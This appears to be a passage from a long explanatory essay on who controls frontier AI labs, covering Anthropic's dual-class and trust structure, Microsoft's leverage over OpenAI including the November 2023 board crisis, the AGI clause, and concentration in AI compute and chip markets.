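The founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders also own Class A stock, which gives each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, according to the prospectus. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61% of the total vote.

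Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that when the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock. If one founder had left and the remaining six split evenly, a proposal with 70% support among Class A holders would also get 70% of the founders' votes and pass. Public investors would decide the matter only because the founders were deadlocked.

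The arrangement can continue after most of the founders leave. It starts to end if, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company, which holds the share. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, a further period of 450 days then begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. Other events can end the arrangement, including the dissolution of the founders' company. While the share exists and three founders remain, two of them could direct a majority of the general vote on ordinary questions.

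Investors had some say in whether to accept these arrangements. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking existing shareholders to approve the founders' special share before the listing.

### The trust, and how to overrule it

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote lets them elect three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, The Tech Portal reports. The board's makeup matters more for safety than the voting percentages do, because shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model. Managers decide that, and the board can overrule or replace them.

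Anthropic designed the trust to be independent and run by people with no financial interest in the company. It is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors. In late October 2026 it had four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

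The trustees don't manage the company or set its strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can't dismiss Amodei themselves. They could elect four directors willing to do so, or remove directors who refused. That power is real but slow to use against a release planned for next week, unless the current directors are prepared to act.

The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) describes the board as it stood in early October, before the company rewrote its charter for the listing. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would therefore have had the deciding vote in a three–three split over delaying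 a model, but presumably not in one over his own dismissal.

That charter also protected the trust by requiring Anthropic to warn it before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust's directors time to object.

The founders can't take away the trust's powers on their own. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change those powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the early October charter, which let shareholders convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares only if the trust agreed. He concluded that the mechanism had to be in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

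The listing introduced Class E stock, which lets employees vote on what *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls "specified protections". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a blogger who follows the AI industry, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, the founders' share must also still exist, and enough of the founders must agree on how to vote it. Amazon and Google have no general vote with which to support either side.

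Suppose the trust's four directors refuse to release a model that the founders think is safe. The founders can't remove those directors, so they would have to persuade the staff to vote with them to change the trust itself. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they know more about its models than any outside shareholder. But many also own stock that would lose value in a long delay, and they work for the founders.

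Press accounts of the filing mostly leave out how large a vote this takes, which is a serious gap. If a bare majority of staff is enough, popular founders could probably win the vote in a crisis, so the trust would be a weak check on them. A threshold of, say, 85% would let a fairly small group of worried employees protect the trust.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the trust would use its powers as its name suggests, and sees it as suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees' backgrounds partly support him, since none is known mainly for work on AI safety. But they can take expert advice, and a trustee who doesn't depend on the AI industry for a living may find it easier to say no.

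### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI reaches a similar result with a simpler structure. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, and can remove them at any time. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company when this structure took effect in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft, but its power to choose the board doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Microsoft can't elect a director, and in July 2024 it gave up its non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board.

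Contracts protect Microsoft's interests in OpenAI. The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so it can benefit from them without a seat on the board.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, because their offices protect charitable assets. Both agreed not to oppose it, on conditions:

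- The Foundation keeps its power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety and security committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can order the company to hold back a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, where he may only observe.
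- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

Anthropic's directors have more discretion over safety than OpenAI's. Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's directors may put safety first, but the form doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance these interests. Amazon could bring such a suit with its non-voting shares, but someone harmed by a model could not. OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule on safety, and two elected officials outside the company have an interest in whether they follow it.

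The OpenAI Foundation's board can dismiss the company's directors, but this is a weaker check because the two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring took effect, only Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The attorneys general required at least two of the Foundation's directors to be off the company's board within a year, though two would still be a small minority.

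### Control by insiders

The claim that cloud providers legally control the independent labs is therefore mostly wrong. They do not elect a majority of either lab's board, and neither lab's rules let them dismiss its chief executive. The best evidence for the claim is the CMA's finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, which falls short of control.

In 2024, Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* asked whether Anthropic's structure could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of the $7 billion it had raised in the previous year. Anthropic has since taken far more money from both without giving either a general vote, though they might still be able to get their way by other means.

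Keeping investors from controlling the labs has left a few people in charge. Four founders can direct most of Anthropic's general vote, and a handful of trustees, who pick their own successors, choose most of its board. At OpenAI, the Foundation's directors choose the company's board, largely from among themselves. Control is no more widely shared at the integrated labs. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, while Anthropic's plan spreads it more widely, among seven executives. But those seven have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so they are less likely to check one another than strangers would be.

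A good argument for this arrangement is that a lab that has to please investors every quarter will find it hard to hold back a profitable model. Anthropic tells its shareholders that it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, and investors who can't vote the founders out can't easily punish them for doing so. Anthropic describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

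The same protection applies if the founders turn out to be reckless, or change their minds about safety. Investors usually want growth, which makes them an unreliable source of caution, but a large shareholder that feared a ruinous accident would have a strong financial reason to demand a delay. At Anthropic such a shareholder could complain, sell its shares or perhaps sue. Only the chief executive and the board, whom the public does not elect, would have the power to stop a release.

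## Whether investors can sway a lab without controlling it

An investor that can't elect a lab's directors may still have leverage over it by threatening to withhold something the lab needs. The threat is stronger the more the lab would lose by refusing, and that loss tends to grow once the lab and the investor have started working together.

### The hold-up problem

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the classic account of what economists call the hold-up problem. Before a company invests in equipment or skills that suit one partner, it can shop around for a good price. Afterwards, the investment is worth much less with anyone else, so the partner can demand better terms. The most the partner can take is the quasi-rent, which is the difference between what the investment earns with that partner and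 what it would earn in its next-best use.

Suppose Alder, the invented lab, earns $50 million a year from its model before paying for computing. Several providers offer it machines for $20 million a year. It picks Birch and spends months fitting its software to Birch's chips. At renewal, Birch asks for $45 million a year. If no other provider has machines that Alder can use, Alder will pay, because keeping $5 million is better than closing down. Birch could raise the price to almost $50 million, nearly $30 million more than it first charged.

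Now suppose Cedar still has machines at $20 million a year, and moving to them would cost Alder $6 million in rewritten software. Birch can't charge more than $26 million for the year, because Alder could switch for that amount. Without Cedar's offer, Birch could add up to $30 million to its price. With the offer, it can add at most $6 million, even if Alder never buys anything from Cedar. If Alder had kept its software running on both kinds of chip, Birch could add almost nothing. But if Cedar rents its last spare machines to someone else, Birch can add the full $30 million again.

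Instead of taking the $6 million in cash, Birch could keep the price at $20 million and ask Alder to launch its next model in March rather than June. Alder's managers would agree if they expected the early launch to cost the company less than $6 million. In estimating that cost, they would count harm to strangers only to the extent that they expected Alder to pay for it.

Not all economists think hold-ups are common. The standard example is General Motors, which bought Fisher Body, the company that made its car bodies. *The holdup game* (2020) recounts that Ronald Coase considered whether the threat of a hold-up explained the purchase, but decided that contracts could generally prevent hold-ups. Klein replied that Coase's view of contracting was too simple. Contracts do protect AI labs to some extent, since a provider can't raise a price that it has fixed for seven years. But a fast-growing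 lab needs more compute long before its contract ends, and has to bargain over whatever price its suppliers then ask.

### How Microsoft gained leverage over OpenAI

The best evidence of leverage over a frontier lab comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused them of betraying its non-profit mission. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, read more than 200 documents from the case.

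At first OpenAI could make its suppliers compete for its business. In 2016 it was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million, and Altman switched to Microsoft for a better offer. When Microsoft balked at the cost of a project to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2, OpenAI took the work to Google. A Microsoft executive worried in 2018 that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff".

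OpenAI gave up much of this freedom in the 2019 deal that made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. The deal also required approval for "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure, from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions alone. This legal right fell short of control because it let Microsoft stop certain changes but not order any.

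Microsoft also had leverage over matters the veto didn't cover, because it could withhold its next investment. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said OpenAI had to reach that goal to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. Altman may have exaggerated Microsoft's demand to motivate his staff.

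Microsoft had also made itself dependent on OpenAI, so by November 2023 each company could seriously damage the other. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't afford to build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for its own researchers, and that it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board then had six members. On the evening of Thursday 16 November, four of them told Murati, by now the chief technology officer, that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to replace him temporarily. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

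They told Altman at noon on Friday and published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By that night the head of research and a few other researchers had resigned too.

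On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. The papers were ready to file when the state office opened on Monday morning. NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* reports that the subsidiary was also meant to buy the OpenAI equity of staff who moved. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion. That would have averaged more than $30 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

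The directors sought their own solution by meeting Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever confirmed in testimony summarised in The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Drew, a reporter at The Information, writes that, according to Sutskever's deposition, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". The talks ended without a merger, which would have put two of the leading labs under one management and concentrated the industry further.

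On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday, employees published a letter telling the board that they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 700 people eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

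By Tuesday the negotiations had turned to who would sit on the new board, and Altman texted Microsoft's executives for their opinions. GeekWire's account of the unredacted messages shows that Nadella and Scott objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella also opposed Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board, and testified that he rejected both because of their ties to competitors. Altman then proposed D'Angelo, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and the software executive Bret Taylor. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was "too risky". Altman asked whether Microsoft would accept him, and Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. OpenAI announced that night that Altman would return as chief executive under those three directors.

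### What forced the board to give in

Microsoft never had the power to reinstate Altman, and Nadella testified that he didn't demand it. McCauley remembered that Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been". Both accounts may be right, since Nadella could make his wishes clear without demanding anything. He also said that the board was free to ignore his views on candidates. Neither of the people he opposed joined the board, but Summers did despite Smith's objection, so Microsoft's influence over the appointments had limits.

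The employees' threat to leave was the immediate reason the board gave in. Without its employees, OpenAI would have had models and contracts but few people able to run or improve the models. Microsoft didn't create their loyalty to Altman, since the first resignations came before its offer. But quitting OpenAI would ordinarily have meant looking for a new job and losing valuable shares. Microsoft offered to hire everyone together and was prepared to make up for the lost equity, which made the threat easy to believe when it might otherwise have collapsed within a week.

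The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back quickly. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Nobody can say how many signed for this reason, and some signed out of loyalty or because their colleagues had. Sutskever, who owned a large stake, testified that he wasn't worried about losing his equity and that he changed sides to save the company from destruction.

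The board made all this worse by failing to explain itself. It had a case, including a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Altman denied being dishonest. Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. This secrecy also left staff and Microsoft without the board's reasons when it acted. In a Sunday morning email published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Scott told colleagues that the dismissal resulted from Sutskever being "increasingly at odds with his boss".

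A fuller explanation might have won over some of the staff, but it wouldn't have changed what Microsoft could do if OpenAI collapsed. During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. But destroying the company probably wouldn't have stopped its work, because Microsoft was ready to hire the staff and already had rights to the technology. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," Nadella told a magazine, in a remark quoted by The American Bazaar. He later said he was trying to reassure customers. Even if his claim was overstated, much of the work would probably have moved to Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority.

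The employees therefore decided the outcome in practice, and Microsoft's offer gave them much more leverage. The directors did win some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, D'Angelo kept his seat, and the new directors commissioned an investigation into the dismissal. But Toner and McCauley left the board, and later directors knew what had happened to those who used its strongest power, firing the chief executive.

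### Money that depended on a new structure

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to take that power away from the non-profit altogether. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the non-profit would receive shares and spend its money on charitable work. The non-profit could no longer have dismissed the company's directors the way the board had dismissed Altman.

OpenAI needed to change its structure because investors wanted ordinary shares. Since 2019 it had capped what each investor could earn, and Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* explains that profits above the cap belonged to the non-profit. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 reportedly gained the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI had not changed its structure within two years.

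SoftBank set a tighter deadline when it led a much larger round in 2025. GeekWire reports that this financing could not proceed unless OpenAI completed its restructuring by the end of the year. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article on the final deal, puts the amount at risk at up to $10 billion. The $10 billion figure is more plausible for SoftBank's own position, because its announcement of the round allowed it to reduce its investment if OpenAI missed the deadline. Even so, OpenAI would have lost billions of dollars it was counting on to pay for compute.

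Musk went to court to stop the plan, and a group that included former OpenAI employees and Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. According to Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025), OpenAI dropped the full conversion in May 2025 after pressure from regulators and critics. It kept the non-profit in control and restructured only the company beneath it.

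Microsoft still had to agree, because its veto over "Major Decisions" covered the change. With SoftBank's deadline approaching, Microsoft could demand major concessions in return for its consent. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated that OpenAI was worth $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. The two companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, before dilution by later investors. Microsoft also obtained longer rights to OpenAI's technology, but it gave up some of its own privileges in the deal. Refusing would have hurt Microsoft too, since it owned so much of a company that needed the money.

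The restructuring ended the caps on investors' returns. Suppose those caps had totaled $300 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion in profits, the non-profit would have received $700 billion under the old rules, but would receive about $260 billion with the ordinary stake of roughly 26% it held after the restructuring. If OpenAI paid out only $200 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules and would now receive about $52 billion. The non-profit therefore gains from the change if OpenAI does moderately well and loses if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

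The old caps may have protected the public less than they appeared to. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and hardly constraining. A January 2023 Microsoft memo projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, and a footnote described an increase of 20% a year from 2025. If that increase applied to the cap, as seems likely, it would have doubled the cap in about four years.

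SoftBank's condition clearly helped change how OpenAI divides its profits. The condition is much weaker evidence that investors can strip a safety-minded board of its authority, because the non-profit kept its power to appoint the directors and SoftBank invested anyway. OpenAI's managers also wanted the new structure, so they needed little persuading. The attorneys general had the opposite aim and could have gone to court, which gave them leverage that Toner and McCauley lacked.

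### The clause on artificial general intelligence

Another part of the Microsoft agreement originally gave OpenAI leverage over its investor. Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose access to later models. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how this clause changed from 2019, and the table combines his account with the companies' announcements.

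| Date | What AGI would have changed | How the parties would recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI | OpenAI's board would decide |
| 2023 | Microsoft would lose access to later models | Systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but keep using models and products until 2032 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel would verify it |
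| February 2026 | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms on payments or the licence | The published terms give no test |

The 2023 definition became public only in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given investors. The definition replaced a judgement about a machine's abilities with one about money. A system could have been dangerous without being able to earn $100 billion, so the clause was already a poor safety measure by then.

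OpenAI's right to declare AGI still gave it leverage over Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw the right as a way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. Microsoft used the 2025 negotiations to reduce that risk. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft's rights to models and products would survive AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if a panel verified AGI. Microsoft also gained permission to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, which gave the industry another potential competitor at the frontier.

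The amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April made OpenAI's revenue-share payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. The announcement never mentions AGI, and the companies haven't published the full contract, but the wording is hard to read any other way.

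Microsoft lost leverage in the same amendment. Its licence is no longer exclusive, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, and a cap limits the revenue-share payments, reportedly to $38 billion. OpenAI had become harder for Microsoft to pressure because it had found a second supplier on a comparable scale. When Amazon pledged its $50 billion in February, OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute that deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The companies remain closely tied. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

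### Whether leverage has led to a dangerous release

The strongest evidence of an investor pushing OpenAI to commercialise is the 2022 revenue target. The court documents also show that in January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when ChatGPT would have a paid subscription and told him that "sooner is best". OpenAI launched one on 1 February. Charging for a chatbot millions already used for free did not make it more dangerous, and Altman said the main reason to hurry was a lack of computing capacity.

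Testimony about skipped safety reviews points to Altman instead. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the internal safety board. McCauley described a similar incident involving the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, according to The Next Web. Neither account attributes the decision to skip review to Microsoft. Altman may have felt pressure to please investors, but a chief executive can want to launch quickly without that pressure.

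GeekWire's account of the documents describes no case in which Microsoft made OpenAI release a model that its safety staff considered dangerous. This is some evidence that Microsoft didn't, because Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits and had good reason to embarrass Microsoft. But they were trying to prove that OpenAI had betrayed a charity, and might have left out a dispute about testing that didn't help their case. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but its verdict concerned his legal claims and doesn't settle how much influence Microsoft had.

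For a weakened board to lead to a catastrophe, the old board must also have been willing and able to stop a dangerous release. It had little chance to stop releases even before the crisis, since board members Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. The board could still replace the chief executive, but opposition from Microsoft and the staff made that power hard to use.

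Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggested directors had a background in safety, and Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up", meaning the company. An investor with that priority would have more reason to support a delay if a danger threatened its investment than if the danger fell mainly on other people.

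Anthropic's trust could face a similar revolt if its directors dismissed Amodei. Google or Amazon could offer jobs to the whole staff without needing a vote at Anthropic. The staff might side with the trust, particularly if the directors explained a specific danger before they acted. But the directors would have to persuade the people who build the models while a company with several times Anthropic's cash flow was offering to hire them.

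## Whether competition keeps the frontier open

The case for worry also depends on a few companies continuing to dominate the market for the most capable AI. An investor with leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic would then have influence over a large part of the frontier. If a new lab could catch up with them within a year or two, that investor would influence only one company among many.

In a concentrated market, a few companies hold most of the market, but they aren't necessarily hard to displace. Suppose Alder, the invented lab, sells 90% of all AI models, but any competent team could build an equally good one in three months. Alder would soon lose customers if it doubled its prices. Economists call a market contestable when newcomers can realistically enter it. If ten labs each had a tenth of the market and nobody could buy the chips to start an eleventh, the market would be much less concentrated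 but closed to newcomers.

### Measuring concentration

Competition regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). They take each company's market share in per cent, square it and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one of the four instead has 70% and the others have 10% each, the index rises to 5,200, because squaring gives large companies more weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, just under two in this case. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies that threshold to every stage of producing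 AI, from models to minerals.

Calculating the index requires market shares, and the best available ones for compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the peak speed of all a company's AI chips. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million, of which Meta owned 2.3 million. The figure for Google comes from Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rounded from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

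| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5% | 25 |
| All five | 14.2 million | 71% | 1,227 |

Smaller owners hold the other 29%. If there are very many of them, their squared shares add almost nothing and the index is about 1,230. If none of them owns more than Oracle, they could add at most about 140, which would happen if five held 5% each and one held 4%. The index for compute ownership is therefore between about 1,230 and 1,370, well below the threshold. A merger of Google and Microsoft would add 850 points (2 × 25 × 17) and take the index above 2,000.

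Chip design gives a very different result. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that in the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei 132,000. Their shares of the combined total were about 65.5%, 21.6%, 5.0%, 4.9% and 2.9%, respectively. The squares of these shares add up to roughly 4,820, close to the 5,000 for two companies with equal shares.

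These numbers depend on how the market is defined. Meta has no cloud business, so a lab looking for compute can't simply rent Meta's chips, and the market a lab faces is smaller than the table suggests. The definition matters even more when measuring concentration among the labs themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five frontier labs used at the end of 2025: about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for xAI. If those five labs are the whole market, the index is about 2,220, which is highly concentrated. If the market is all the AI compute in the world, the five labs contribute only about 210 to the index.

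Akimitsu calculates an index of about 1,150 for frontier models, using shares of usage on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many models. The true index for model usage is probably a good deal higher, because OpenRouter's users like to switch between models and its data leave out most of the roughly one billion people who use OpenAI's products.

### Why the leaders might stay ahead

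Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue that economies of scale and scope push the market for large AI models towards concentration. Akimitsu calls their work the most rigorous economics on this question.

Labs have economies of scale because training a model costs the same however many customers they get. Say training costs Alder $100 million and serving a customer costs $50 a year. Alder's average cost per customer in the first year is $150 with one million customers and $60 with ten million. A newcomer with an equally good model and one million customers would have to charge $150 to break even, while Alder, with ten million, could charge $100 and still make a large profit.

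A company has economies of scope when it can use the same asset to make several products more cheaply than separate companies could. Google uses its AI chips for search, advertising and DeepMind's research, and rents them to outside customers through its cloud. Unlike a start-up that sells only a chatbot, it can therefore spread the cost of designing the chips across these businesses.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cumulative advantage in which a lab with more compute builds better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more compute. Recent figures fit this pattern. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion to $6 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing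 power in 2025, while the world's total tripled.

If that difference in growth lasted, the leaders would soon use most of the world's compute. Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total, the top of its estimate for the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third annually, reaching 36% after two years and 84% after five.

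Epoch calls the illustration naive, and the labs probably can't keep growing that fast. As their share of compute neared 100%, they could grow only as fast as the industry produced chips. The industry's spending on chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch therefore expects the frontier labs' compute growth to slow, the labs to dominate the industry, or both.

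The cumulative advantage can also fail, because more compute doesn't reliably produce a better model. At the end of 2025, Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI used, although DeepMind had to share it with the rest of the company. Yet in May 2026, Epoch judged that DeepMind was behind both OpenAI and Anthropic at writing software with AI agents. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented and was still trying to catch up. Anthropic "almost certainly" had less compute than OpenAI in 2025, but its revenue then more than tripled in three months. A lab does still need an enormous amount of compute to compete.

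The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of large technology companies, expects the cloud owners to benefit whichever lab wins. If compute stays scarce, they profit from controlling the supply. If models become more efficient, they can serve more customers at lower cost and add AI to products people already use, such as Microsoft's office software.

The second half of this argument relies on the Jevons paradox, the idea that people may use more of a resource in total when technology lets them use it more efficiently. Suppose the computing needed to answer a question falls by half, and the price per question does too. If customers then ask three times as many questions, they spend 50% more on computing. If they ask only one and a half times as many, they spend 25% less, and the cloud owners are left with idle machines. So far demand has grown fast enough. Epoch reports that the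 price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though new chips had kept delivering more computing per dollar.

But "always" is too strong. By 2026, the largest cloud owners were spending most of their operating profits on new capacity, and they would suffer if demand fell. The argument also applies to the cloud owners as a group, and an individual owner can still lose its position. AI Now pointed to Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud, and to its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue. Within about a year of that analysis, Microsoft had lost the exclusivity and accepted a cap on the payments. Cloud owners may well collect much of the industry's revenue without any of them having a secure hold on a particular lab.

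### Concentration further up the supply chain

Akimitsu argues that people who worry about concentration in AI mostly look at its least concentrated parts. The concentration index rises steeply as he follows the supply chain from finished models back towards raw materials. The table gives some of his figures, as of July 2026.

| Stage | What it provides | Largest share | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
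| Models | Usage on OpenRouter | 19%, one company | About 1,150 |
| Cloud | Rented computing of all kinds | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
| Design software | Tools for designing chips | 74%, three companies | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Fast memory beside the AI chip | 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Joins memory and logic into a working chip | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits | 100%, ASML | About 10,000 |
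| Gallium | A metal used in chips | 99%, China | 9,804 |

The cloud figure can be checked against Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), which gave Amazon 29% of spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The squares of those numbers add up to exactly 1,410. Akimitsu leaves out the squares of companies that his sources don't list separately, so his figures are if anything too low. The cloud market also includes ordinary data storage and business software, so it is only a rough guide to AI computing.

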